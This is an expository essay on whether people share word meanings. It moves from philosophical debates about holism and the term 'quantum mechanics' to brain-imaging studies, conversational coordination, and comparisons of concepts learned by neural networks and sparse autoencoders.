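A more serious objection is that reference alone leaves out differences that affect how people think. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues developed matrix mechanics, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published wave mechanics. The two looked so different that a physicist could accept one and doubt the other, until Schrödinger and others showed that they were mathematically equivalent. Frege's argument about names like Orwell and Blair applies here too. If reference were all there was to meaning, this discovery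 would have been trivial, so physicists' thoughts about the theory must have differed in some way that reference doesn't capture.

Fodor accepted a purely referential theory of content anyway. As an atomist, he held that each concept gets its content independently of all the others, from the things in the world that cause a person to use it. According to Block, Fodor even allowed for a mind with only one belief. But those causes can include things to which a person applies the concept by mistake. If the novelist also applies "quantum mechanics" to statistics textbooks, an atomist has to explain why her concept refers to quantum mechanics rather than to either quantum mechanics or statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports no consensus even among atomists on how to do this.

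Other philosophers, including Block, divide meaning into reference, which people can share, and a holistic inner role, which they can't. The physicist and the novelist can then contradict each other because they refer to the same theory, while their different inner roles explain why they say and do such different things. Fodor and Lepore asked what connects the two. If they were independent, a word could have the inner role of "water" but refer to the number four.

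### Which links count?

Perhaps only a few links fix a word's meaning, a view philosophers call molecularism or localism. "Chase" might mean "try to catch", and everything else a person believes about chasing would belong to her conception of it. "Quantum mechanics" might have essential links to "physical theory", "matter and light" and "very small scale". The novelist, the student and the physicist all have these links, so they would share the concept despite their other differences.

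Choosing these links over others requires a principled reason, but Quine said no principled distinction between them could be drawn. *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* (2020) calls this challenge the Principled Basis Argument.

The history of physics makes it hard to be confident about which beliefs are part of a word's meaning. In 1913 Bohr described electrons as moving around the atomic nucleus in definite orbits, and for some years this was one of physicists' most important beliefs about electrons in atoms. Physicists abandoned the orbits when they developed quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. If the orbits had been part of the meaning of "electron", physicists would have started talking about something else instead of discovering that they had been wrong about electrons.

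Even links that seem certain to hold may not. Block imagines a planet where people use "water" for H₂O, as we do, but where water is very rare and most of the things they call "liquids" are fine-grained solids that only look liquid. "Water is a liquid" would be false there, although the link from "water" to "liquid" seems as likely as any to be part of a definition.

But as Block argues, it doesn't follow that every link counts. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs separate a bald man from one who isn't, yet some men clearly aren't bald. The boundary between meaning and belief could be vague too. The link from "quantum mechanics" to "physics" would clearly be part of the meaning, and the link to the physicist's worst exam would clearly not be.

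The philosopher David Lewis suggested another way to avoid an exact list: requiring most of the important links instead of all. Suppose "quantum mechanics" has three: it deals with very small things, it often allows energy only in fixed amounts, and it predicts probabilities rather than certain outcomes. Anyone who accepts at least two would have the concept. The student may know about small things and fixed amounts of energy, and the novelist about small things and probabilities. Both would have the concept, although they share only one link.

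In general, if there are n important links and each person must have at least k of them, any two people share at least

2k − n

of them, provided this number isn't negative. With ten links and a minimum of seven, they share at least four. A lower minimum admits more people, but it also makes it more likely, as Block notes, that the description fits more than one thing. Classical statistical mechanics, which treats a gas as a crowd of molecules, also deals with very small things and predicts probabilities. It would pass the two-out-of-three test for quantum mechanics.

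Jackman (1999) argues in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* that holism doesn't imply that every difference in a person's links changes what she means. The winner of an election depends on every vote, but changing one vote rarely changes the winner. Similarly, a meaning could depend on all of a person's beliefs even if many different sets of beliefs would produce the same meaning. The physicist and the novelist could then both mean quantum mechanics, although nothing they believe is irrelevant in principle. Philosophers who take this view don't have to separate relevant links from irrelevant ones. But they still have to explain how beliefs determine a meaning, and nobody has produced rules for this like the rules that determine a winner from votes.

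### Similar instead of identical

Holists can also accept that no two people mean exactly the same thing but deny that this is a problem. Block and the philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. On this view, Bohr and Einstein could disagree because they meant similar enough things by "quantum mechanics" that one rejected roughly what the other accepted. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) likewise grants that holism has, in principle, the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it avoids them in practice.

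Fodor and Lepore replied that similarity of meaning depends on sameness of meaning, which holists give up. Counting the beliefs that the physicist and the novelist share is the obvious way to measure how similar their meanings are. Both believe that quantum mechanics is part of physics, but a holist has to say that "physics" also means something different to each of them, so they don't strictly share even this belief.

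The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a measure of similarity based on nerve-cell activity instead of a count of beliefs. In his state-space semantics, two concepts are similar if their patterns of activity, plotted as points, lie close together. Fodor and Lepore objected that this works only within one brain. Comparing the physicist's point with the novelist's requires knowing that the points lie in the same space. For that, the dimensions of both spaces must stand for the same things, which again presupposes sameness of meaning.

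Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that nobody needs to match the dimensions, because comparing the distances between points is enough, as in the example of Ann and Ben. They developed the method further in a longer paper in 2000. To test the idea, they trained small artificial neural networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four formats, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. They then recorded the activity of each network's middle layer in response to 627 samples and correlated the networks' tables of distances.

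Correlations between networks that received the same format were above 0.87, although each network had started from different random settings. In a second experiment, the networks had three to ten units in the middle layer, so their spaces had different numbers of dimensions. The average correlation between networks with the same format was still 0.93. This directly answers the objection that people's spaces must have the same dimensions to be comparable.

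The results for different formats are less impressive than they look. Networks that used three of the formats had correlations above 0.8 with one another, but these formats were already correlated at about 0.6 or more before any training. The remaining format, which gave each sample only its number in a list sorted by colour, had almost nothing in common with the others, and networks trained on it matched the rest less well. In the second experiment, their correlation with networks that received readings of the light itself was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell think is most likely due to shorter training. The researchers had also taught all the networks the same five categories. The physicist and the student may likewise have learned from the same textbook, but the novelist has not been taught to sort problems in quantum mechanics as a physicist would.

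Matching distances don't guarantee that two systems represent the same things, since one system's table of distances could have a violin where the other's has a photon. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing similarity structures can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms that produce them. The result depends on the choice of measure, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the research literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods". So Fodor and Lepore were wrong that similarity across different spaces makes no sense, but such similarity comes in several kinds, and holists still have to say which kind is similarity of meaning.

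Later work uses language models to study how far a change in one part of a web of words disturbs the rest. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, built a small model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. They then added an Ernest Hemingway short story of fewer than 1,500 words and rebuilt the model. As a holist would expect, the added text affected words throughout the model. The similarity between "know" and "understand", for example, rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. But the nine words closest to "know" stayed the same, in the same order. "Glass" changed much more, because it occurs only twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café. Its closest neighbours changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter".

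A larger model gave similar results. The researchers started with about 143 million words of Wikipedia and added 21 million from the Stanford Encyclopedia. The neighbours of "can" hardly changed. "Atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the Stanford text, kept seven of its ten closest neighbours.

Grindrod and colleagues conclude that what matters is a word's position relative to others, and that this is stable for common words and changes for rare ones when their use changes. This weakens the objection that a small change must disrupt the whole language. However, their experiments resemble one person who reads a little more, since each pair of models has most of its text in common. The physicist and the novelist have read mostly different things. The program behind the larger model also gives somewhat different results each time it runs, even on the same text,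 and the researchers don't report how much of the change in "atomism" could come from this. (Whether numbers computed from text capture meaning at all is a separate dispute.)

Holists must also say how similar two meanings have to be for people to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues suggest there may be no threshold. Someone who says he likes peas may be served marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like, and only then notice that he and the cook understood the word differently. Alternatively, researchers could look for a threshold by observing when people complain of misunderstandings.

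"Quantum mechanics" is a difficult case for either suggestion. If the physicist's closest neighbours for the term are "operator" and "Hamiltonian", and the novelist's are "cat" and "uncertainty", their meanings aren't very similar by this measure. But the novelist can still ask the physicist when quantum mechanics began and understand the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example. Someone who has never been to Omaha may share almost no beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, yet the two can talk about the city without difficulty.

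The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami proposed that only the beliefs relevant to a conversation determine what people mean in it. When someone offers sugar for coffee, the belief that sugar is sweet is relevant, but beliefs about where it comes from are not. When the novelist asks for a date in the history of quantum mechanics, it may be enough that both people think of it as a theory that physicists developed. So context can make two meanings similar, or even the same, when people's whole conceptions are very different. Context helps less in an argument, because the disputed belief is relevant and the two people don't share it. Bilgrami excludes disputed beliefs from the shared content, but these often explain why people act differently.

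Joey Pollock proposed in 2020 that two people's concepts can be similar because the perceptual representations at the edges of their webs are similar, even if the concepts are never identical. Her comparison requires neither shared concepts nor facts about the outside world. This is promising for words close to experience, such as "red" or "sour", but quantum mechanics is much further from experience. The physicist and the novelist may both have seen the striped pattern that light makes after it passes through two slits, but most of what distinguishes the physicist's understanding is mathematical, many links away from anything she can see.

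### Meaning in public use

Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher, doubted that private associations matter to meaning. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagined that everyone has a box whose contents they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only from looking at his own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. If people could still use the word "beetle" with each other, its use would not depend on what was in the boxes.

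Wittgenstein was writing about sensations such as pain, but his example also applies to the images people associate with "quantum mechanics". The physicist may picture a graph, the student a page of a textbook and the novelist a cat. If all three use the term in the same ways, accept the same corrections and recognise the same things as examples, these images make no difference to what they mean. On this view, a brain scan that revealed the images would not reveal the meaning of the term.

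The comparison applies only to associations that don't affect how a person uses the word. But the novelist connects quantum mechanics with a world in which nothing is certain, so she calls a love affair with an unpredictable ending "quantum", which the physicist would not do. Anyone who identifies meaning with use therefore has to decide whose use counts. If every use counts, the novelist can't be mistaken, and if only some do, philosophers again need a principled way to choose them.

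One option is to base meaning on the beliefs and inferences of a community instead of an individual. Experts are the natural choice for "quantum mechanics", but they disagree about whether it implies parallel worlds, and they learn something new almost every day. If all their beliefs contributed to the meaning, it would also change almost every day. The American philosopher Robert Brandom bases meaning on the inferences people should make, which change less than the ones they do make. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that even these can change for reasons that seem irrelevant to meaning. If the price of gold rose above that of platinum, people should no longer infer that gold is worth less per ounce, but "gold" would still mean the same.

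Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, agreed that meaning must be open to other people but denied that speakers need a shared set of rules. The title of his 1986 essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century play, who says it when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Her listeners understand her anyway. Davidson described this with two theories, or ways of interpreting a speaker. A listener's prior theory is how he is prepared to interpret her before she speaks, and his passing theory is how he interprets what she says on this occasion. He understands her if his passing theory is the one she intends him to use. Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is, as many philosophers and linguists had supposed, a fixed system that speakers learn beforehand and then apply.

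Suppose the novelist says her sales have made a quantum leap. In physics, a quantum leap is a change, usually tiny, between energy states, but the physicist realises she means a huge increase. Her prior theory of the phrase may differ from his, but the conversation succeeds because he interprets the phrase as she intended. When she later asks about quantum leaps in atoms, he interprets the phrase in its physics sense. Neither has to change their general associations with the phrase.

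The British philosopher Michael Dummett replied to Davidson that speakers hold themselves responsible to the accepted meanings of words, rather than using words as they please. This explains why Mrs Malaprop has made a mistake even though people understand her. If the novelist says that quantum mechanics proves that nothing is certain, the physicist could interpret her claim as true, perhaps by taking "quantum mechanics" to mean an outlook on life. But she would probably rather he took her to be talking about physics and told her that she is wrong.

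### What two speakers share

The views differ most clearly over what happens when the novelist says this and the physicist denies it.

| View | What the physicist and the novelist share | Do they disagree about quantum mechanics? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict holism | no meaning, since their beliefs differ | no, because they express different claims |
| Fodor's atomism | a concept with the same reference, whatever else they believe | yes |
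| Putnam's and Burge's externalism | the reference and, for Burge, the concept, through the community and its experts | yes, if the novelist uses the term as part of that community |
| Localism | the few links that fix the meaning | yes, if both have those links and the dispute isn't about one of them |
| Similarity | meanings that are alike to some degree | to some degree |
| Wittgenstein's view of use | a practice of using, explaining and correcting the term | yes, if they take part in the same practice |
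| Davidson's view of interpretation | an understanding of this particular remark | yes, if the physicist interprets it as she intended |

Several of these answers can be true together. The novelist can refer to the same theory as the physicist and share a few central links with her, even if the rest of their conceptions are very different. If the whole conception is the meaning, as a strict holist may insist, then "no two people mean the same thing" only restates that no two people have all the same beliefs and associations. It gives no reason to think that the physicist and the novelist are talking about different theories.

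## How do people come to share a concept such as quantum mechanics?

Physicists learn quantum mechanics from lectures, textbooks, calculations and conversations with people who already know it. Nobody can point to quantum mechanics, so they can't learn it the way a child can learn "dog" by meeting dogs. Students in different countries solve many of the same problems, and their teachers correct many of the same mistakes. This training might give them similar conceptions of the theory, or it might only teach them to write down the same equations.

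### Physics concepts in the scanner

Robert Mason and Marcel Just scanned the brains of nine advanced students of physics or engineering to look for traces of such training (*Neural Representations of Physics Concepts*, 2016). The students first listed two or three properties of each of 30 physics terms, such as "vector" and "motion" for "velocity" (Fitzgerald, *This is your brain on physics*, 2016). They then thought about the terms one at a time in the scanner.

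The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between responses to many items. One dimension was word length. They interpreted four others as picturing motion and its causes (strong for "gravity" and "torque"), periodicity ("sound waves"), algebraic form ("acceleration") and the flow of energy ("electric field"). They then tested how well a computer program could identify the terms from the scans, where guessing would again score 0.5. The program scored 0.75 when trained on the same student's other scans, and 0.71 when trained only on the other students' scans.

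All those terms came from classical physics, much of which people can picture. In *The neuroscience of advanced scientific concepts*, Mason, Schumacher and Just (2021) studied ten working physicists at Carnegie Mellon University, using 45 concepts. Nineteen were post-classical, meaning they mostly date from the twentieth century, are hard to picture and follow rules unlike anything in daily life. They included "wave function", "duality" and "dark matter", though not "quantum mechanics" itself. Each term appeared six times, for four seconds each time, while the physicists thought about properties they had written down beforehand.

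Four dimensions of meaning emerged again, but only two, periodicity and mathematical form, matched the students'. Reinhard Schumacher, the particle physicist on the team, named each dimension based on the concepts at either end. Six physicists who had not been scanned then rated how strongly each concept fitted each description.

| Dimension | Concepts at one end | Concepts at the other end | Correlation between ratings and brain data |
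|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable magnitude | frequency, torque | duality, multiverse | 0.74 |
| Mathematical formulation | commutator, Hamiltonian | quasar, direct current | 0.45 |
| Periodicity | wave function, light | buoyancy, canonical ensemble | 0.47 |
| Classical or post-classical | velocity, force | tachyon, multiverse | 0.35 |

For the ten most extreme concepts on each dimension, the correlations were 0.87 or higher, but those were the concepts Schumacher had mainly used to choose the names. Over all 45 concepts, the ratings accounted for about 55% of the variation on the first dimension and only 12% on the last. None of the physicists could interpret a further dimension. The names are therefore rough labels for what the brain responses have in common.

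The researchers could test for sharing without relying on the names. When the computer had learned from nine physicists' scans, it identified the concepts in the tenth with an average score of 0.70, which puts the right concept about 14th in a list of 45, compared with 23rd for guessing. When it learned from a physicist's own scans, the score was 0.78, or about 11th. Some of this success may again come from word length. But in another test, the researchers predicted the response to each concept from the outside physicists' ratings, using a rule the computer had learned from the other 44 concepts. They left out the brain areas linked to word length, and the score was still 0.70. One group's judgments about a concept therefore helped predict how other physicists' brains responded to it, which would be impossible if those responses were wholly private.

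The claim that everyone has a unique web behind "wave function" is therefore false if it means that physicists share nothing of the concept. The scans don't rule out a weaker version, in which they share only part of it. To compare people, the computer used the 120 voxels whose responses were most alike across the other nine physicists. This is a sensible way to find what physicists have in common, but it can't measure how much they differ. The instructions also favoured common ground, because a physicist who spends four seconds thinking about the properties of a wave function has little time for personal memories, such as failing an exam. Even so, the computer identified a physicist's concepts better when it learned from his own scans than from other people's, although it had far fewer of his own. His personal conceptions could explain this difference, but so could the shape of his brain.

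Mason and colleagues also found signs that training changes the responses. Fifteen of the concepts, all elementary, had been used in the earlier work with students. A computer program used the responses to these concepts to classify each person as a professor or a student, and it was right about all ten professors and five of the nine students. The four students misclassified as professors had all started graduate school, and the other five were undergraduates. Four errors spread at random among the nine students would fall on exactly the graduate students one time in 126. However, the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards, and in such a small group such a split may appear by chance.

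Older behavioural research, described in *Using the force*, makes the interpretation more plausible. It found that people with advanced knowledge of physics sort practice problems by the concept needed to solve them, while novices sort by surface features. A novice may group two problems because both show a block on a slope, but a physicist may separate them because one is about energy and the other about friction. In the terms used for Ann, Ben and Cleo, training changes the similarity structure in roughly the same direction for everybody who takes the course.

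### Students who resemble their class

If learning moves people towards a common pattern, those who have moved further should understand more. Meshulam, Hasenfratz and colleagues tested this during an introductory computer science course at Princeton (*Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students*, 2021). Twenty students watched just over three hours of the course's lecture videos in a scanner over five sessions. In a sixth session they answered 16 exam questions aloud. They had all scored zero on the same exam before the course, and they now scored between 22 and 76 out of 100. Five experts with degrees in computer science also took the exam in the scanner.

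For every 30 seconds of lecture, the researchers correlated each student's pattern of brain activity with the average pattern of the other students, and averaged the results. Students whose patterns were more like their classmates' tended to get better exam scores. The correlation was 0.75 in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and between 0.53 and 0.62 in three regions of the default mode network. During the exam and the short recap videos before it, students whose patterns were more like the class's also tended to have patterns more like the experts'.

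Meshulam and colleagues point out that conscientiousness could produce the result from the lectures without any direct link between similarity and understanding. A conscientious student watches the videos closely, so her brain activity resembles that of other attentive students, and she also studies hard at home. This explanation fits the fact that the exam covered the whole course, although the students saw only about a seventh of its lectures in the scanner. It also fits the finding that similarity in the regions that first process sights and sounds predicted exam scores too, perhaps because better students paid closer attention to the screen.

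The researchers therefore also tested whether each student gave better answers to the questions on which her brain activity was more similar to the class's or the experts'. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, the average correlation between a student's marks and this similarity was 0.28 for the class and 0.23 for the experts. These are much weaker links, corresponding to about 8% and 5% of the variation in a student's marks. But differences in diligence between students can't explain them, because each student was compared only with herself. Longer answers didn't explain them either.

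The questions themselves might explain the correlation between students' marks and the similarity of their brain activity to the experts'. An easy question could earn most students good marks and also put most brains, including the experts', into a similar state. Each student would then show the correlation, even if the similarity was unrelated to her own grasp of the topic. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare different students' marks and similarity on the same question, after allowing for how diligent each student is in general.

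Even a perfect correlation between understanding and similarity to experts' brain activity would not show which causes the other. A student who understands recursion (a procedure that calls itself) gives an answer much like an expert's, and people who are thinking and saying similar things probably have similar brain activity. Understanding would then cause the similarity. It is hard to see how similarity could cause understanding, because similarity is a relation between two brains. If the experts' brains changed overnight, the student's brain would resemble theirs less, but she would understand recursion as well as before. The state of her own brain could cause her understanding, and comparing it with experts' brains only helps identify which states go with understanding. Comparing it with her classmates' brains is less reliable, because a misunderstanding shared by the whole class would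 also make the students' brain activity similar.

Meshulam and colleagues also compared how each student's brain related the questions to one another. Students gave better answers when these relations resembled the class's, but resemblance to the experts' relations was not reliably linked to better answers, perhaps because there were few experts. The researchers also suggest that experts' understanding, which draws on the whole field, may differ in kind from what a first course teaches. If so, passing the course shows that a student shares a concept with others who took it, but only part of her teacher's conception.

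### Where physicists stop agreeing

Experts in quantum mechanics don't all share one conception of it either. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports that the journal *Nature* emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved the theory, and also invited people at a meeting for the theory's centenary to take part. At that meeting, Anton Zeilinger said, "There is no quantum world". Alain Aspect, who had shared a Nobel prize with him for work on quantum phenomena, replied that he disagreed.

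The two men would have no trouble agreeing on a calculation. Suppose an electron can arrive at one of two detectors. Its wave function, the mathematical description of its state, assigns a number called an amplitude to each possibility, here 0.6 for the left detector and 0.8 for the right. Physicists square the amplitudes to get the probabilities:

0.6² = 0.36 and 0.8² = 0.64

Anyone who passes a first course will predict that about 36 electrons in 100 arrive on the left. But interpretations of quantum mechanics differ on what happens to a single electron. On the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Bohr and Heisenberg, it has no definite position until someone measures it. On the many-worlds interpretation, it arrives at both detectors, in different branches of the universe. On David Bohm's interpretation, it follows a definite path throughout, guided by a wave. On epistemic interpretations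 such as Zeilinger's, the amplitudes only describe what somebody knows or should expect.

Of the 1,101 people who answered the survey, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% an epistemic one, 15% many worlds and 7% Bohm's. Based on the full list of answers, two respondents chosen at random would have only about a 19% chance of favouring the same interpretation. (The journal later admitted that it had wrongly grouped many worlds with another interpretation, but only three people are known to have preferred that one.) Experience doesn't seem to remove these differences, since CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found diverse views at every career stage.

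People who chose the same name for their view didn't always hold the same view. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 29% said that the wave function represents something real, and 63% said that it is just information about the probabilities of results. Some apparent disagreements may also be partly about wording. The measured properties of entangled particles stay correlated at any distance, and 39% of survey respondents said that measuring one particle has a real and instantaneous influence on the other. The physicist Flaminia Giacomini told Gibney that some of these respondents may have meant only that their own information changes at once.

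The survey probably exaggerates how much these views matter to physicists. At most about 7% of those invited replied, and people who care about interpretation had more reason to reply. Only 24% of respondents were confident that their favourite interpretation was correct. The physicist Renato Renner thinks many researchers use the theory without engaging deeply with what it means. Some of them may have settled on a conception of the wave function only when they answered the survey, much as Barsalou thought people assemble a concept when they need it.

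Physicists seem to share the parts of their conceptions that teachers and experiments correct, and to differ where correction is missing. A student who squares 0.6 and gets 1.2 loses marks, and a researcher who makes the same mistake gets a prediction that doesn't match the measurements. A student who pictures branching worlds isn't corrected in this way, because the interpretations broadly predict the same results. Experiments could still resolve some of the disagreement. Spontaneous-collapse theories, which 4% of respondents favoured, slightly change the main equation of quantum mechanics, so experiments can test them, and 58% expected experimental results to help decide between the interpretations.

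Like Einstein and Bohr, Zeilinger and Aspect still contradict each other about a single theory, which they identify by the same equations and experiments. Unlike the novelist, they can't defer to experts, because physicists don't agree on these questions.

### Settling on a description

Most people are never tested on the words they use, so they have to correct misunderstandings in conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how people do this using tangrams, abstract shapes that look vaguely like people. Two partners each had the same twelve figures and couldn't see each other's. One, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put them in the same order. They did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

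Such a shape has no standard name, so the director has to propose one. If she says that the next figure looks like someone skating with both arms out, the matcher may accept this by moving on. He may also ask which way the skater is facing, or offer a description of his own. They continue until both accept some version, and according to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs they try to keep their combined effort low. It often takes less effort for the director to try a rough description and let the matcher object than to find a perfect one by herself.

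Two people who keep referring to the same figure soon need fewer words and turns to identify it. *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who needed 54 words and six turns for a figure in the first round, 11 words and two turns in the third, and four words and two turns in the sixth. By then, something like "the ice skater" is enough. A stranger who heard only the last round would have little chance of knowing which figure they meant.

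In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark showed that the terms people settle on depend heavily on the pair. People in two different conversations used the same term for the same common object only 10% of the time, but partners within a conversation kept to the same terms. Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way. Psychologists still debate how far pacts are tied to particular partners, and a later experiment found little evidence that partners keep the same names once their goals or the information they need change.

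If each pair of speakers makes its own pact about words, it isn't obvious how a whole population ends up with the same ones. Robert Hawkins and colleagues offer an answer in *From partners to populations* (2021). In their mathematical model, a speaker is uncertain what her partner takes words to mean, updates her beliefs about him from what he says and does, and carries some of what she has learned over to people she hasn't met.

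Suppose the physicist is explaining measurement to the novelist and wonders what she means by "observer". She could mean a conscious person, as he thinks 60% of people outside physics do, or anything that records a result. Then she remarks that the observer might be a camera. He thinks there is a 10% chance that she would say this if she meant a person, and a 50% chance if she meant any recording device. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she means a person is now

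(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26

or about 23%. One remark has changed his view of the novelist a great deal. It should change his view of strangers much less. If his original 60% was worth as much as having met ten people, six of whom meant a conscious person, he now has the equivalent of 6.23 out of 11, or about 57%. After ten clear conversations with people who all meant a device, the figure would be 6 out of 20, or 30%. He would then start his next conversation with a different assumption, and if other people had had similar conversations, so would they. This is how private agreements can add up to a convention.

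The model also explains why descriptions shrink. At first the director adds detail because she can't tell which words will work. As she becomes less uncertain, she can drop the words she no longer needs. Communities can develop their own conventions in the same way. Miners, for example, use "raise" for a vertical shaft between two levels of a mine. The model reproduces these patterns, but that doesn't prove that people do the same calculations, and Hawkins and colleagues leave open which mental representations change when partners adapt. The physicist's example is easier than most because he had only two meanings to choose between. He could not list everything the novelist might mean by "quantum mechanics".

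### When nobody can ask back

People can resolve a difference in meaning through conversation only if somebody notices it. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, cite earlier research on an official American survey question that asks whether people have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. About half of the respondents interviewed counted only puffs they inhaled, and the rest counted all puffs. Some 23% included only cigarettes they had finished, while 54% included any they had puffed even once. Two people with the same smoking history could therefore give different answers, and neither they nor the statisticians would know that they had interpreted the question differently.

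Duan and Lupyan wanted to find out whether differences in how people judge similarity, like those Marti and colleagues measured, also make communication fail. They first showed that these judgements follow a general tendency. Some people rely heavily on taxonomy, or what kind of thing something is, and say that a train is more like a motorcycle than like a platform. Others give more weight to which things occur together. Among 80 people, those who preferred taxonomy for animals also tended to prefer it for artefacts (correlation 0.33).

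In the main experiment, 48 people each saw 20 words and wrote three one-word clues per word, such as "dog", "rope" and "walk" for "leash". Another 154 people tried to guess the words from the clues. Guesses were more often right when the clue-writer and the guesser both relied on taxonomy. With that held constant, guesses were less often right the more the two people differed in how much they relied on it.

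The effect of the difference was small. Each additional unit of difference lowered the odds of a correct guess by about 12% (coefficient −0.13, 95% interval −0.26 to 0), so a pair that would otherwise succeed half the time would succeed about 47% of the time. The interval means the true effect could be close to zero. The effect appeared only when Duan and Lupyan measured the tendency with artefacts. They think the test with animals may have been less sensitive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that different similarity judgements cause misunderstandings, and fairly good evidence that they don't cause many, at least for words like "leash".

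The guessers also couldn't question the person whose three words they saw, whereas Clark's partners succeeded by checking what each other meant. Duan and Lupyan note that people can clear up misunderstandings in ordinary conversation. Their result is most relevant to surveys, textbooks and written instructions, whose readers can't ask what the writer meant. Even in conversation, people may not think to ask, because they tend to assume that others share their judgements.

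Repair may also be harder for abstract words. Two people who disagree about the colour of penguins can look at one, as a researcher explains in Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*, but they can't do this with "fairness" or "freedom". Quantum mechanics is as abstract as "freedom", but physicists can compare calculations and experimental results to help settle a disagreement. The novelist can't do this until she has learned some of the mathematics, so she and the physicist have to rely on examples and paraphrases, which may leave a difference unnoticed for longer.

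### Enough agreement for the task

When the matcher picks the right tangram, he and the director have understood each other well enough for the task, though he may see a ballet dancer where she sees a skater. Choosing one figure out of twelve takes at most four yes-or-no decisions, so success is little evidence that the partners agree on anything more. In Brennan and Clark's pacts, partners agree on slightly more, because they settle how to think of an object as well as which one it is. But a pact covers only the aspect that both partners have had reason to mention.

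Two people agree well enough for a task if their conceptions lead them to compatible choices whenever the task requires one. They have the same conception only if this would hold for every task, including those neither has faced. A supporter of many worlds and a supporter of the Copenhagen interpretation can build a quantum computer together because they would do the calculations for each step in the same way. The novelist needs to agree with the physicist about less. If her plot depends on whether entangled particles can carry a message faster than light, the two only have to agree that this is impossible.

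Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of a shared conception. Success at many different tasks is better evidence, because two people whose conceptions differ have more chances to make incompatible choices. But tasks reveal a difference only if it affects how people do them, and physicists worked together for a century on tasks that their differences mostly didn't affect. The difference showed up in answers to a single question in *Nature*'s survey, about the experiment in which electrons pass a screen with two slits. Physicists agree on the pattern that the electrons make on the far side. But 31% of respondents said that an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 14% said that it doesn't, and 48% said that the question was meaningless.

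## Do AI models form the same concepts as people?

Physicists who agree on every calculation can still have different conceptions of the wave function. Neural networks that give the same answers can likewise differ internally, even if they have the same design and were trained on the same data.

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer, using adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the errors in the network's output, but it doesn't assign a particular role to each unit. Suppose one unit responds to fur and the next to wheels. If a second network has these two units swapped, along with their outgoing weights, it will give the same output for every picture. The units in a layer of only eight can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Networks can also differ in more than the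 order of their units, because training can end at many settings of the weights that produce similarly small errors.

### What recurs between networks

Researchers can test whether two networks represent their inputs in compatible ways by stitching them together. They feed the output of one network's early layers into the other's later layers through a small trained adapter. If the combination still works well, the representations are compatible. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments of this kind. In one from 2015, researchers successfully joined a network trained to recognise objects to another trained to recognise places. The early layers, which tend to detect simple features such as edges, were more interchangeable than the later ones.

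Different networks also learn similar relations between items. In a 2022 experiment, researchers described each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts instead of by a network's own numbers. This let them connect the first half of a network trained on English to the second half of one trained on French without training an adapter. In 2023 another team found individual units, called "Rosetta neurons", that respond to the same visual pattern across a range of vision models.

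Single units are often a poor guide to what a network represents, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that break down the activity in a layer into simpler parts:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activities in the layer. Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and its z is how much of that pattern is present. Training keeps nearly all the z's at zero for any one input, so only a few features account for each word. People can often describe in a phrase what makes a feature active, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. If every model had one correct list of features, researchers could use it to identify the model's concepts and compare them with another model's.

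Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether such a list exists. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They paired each of about 32,000 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its cosine similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that rebuild the model's activity from it.

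By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Two larger ones, trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest available match responded to characters inside longer words.

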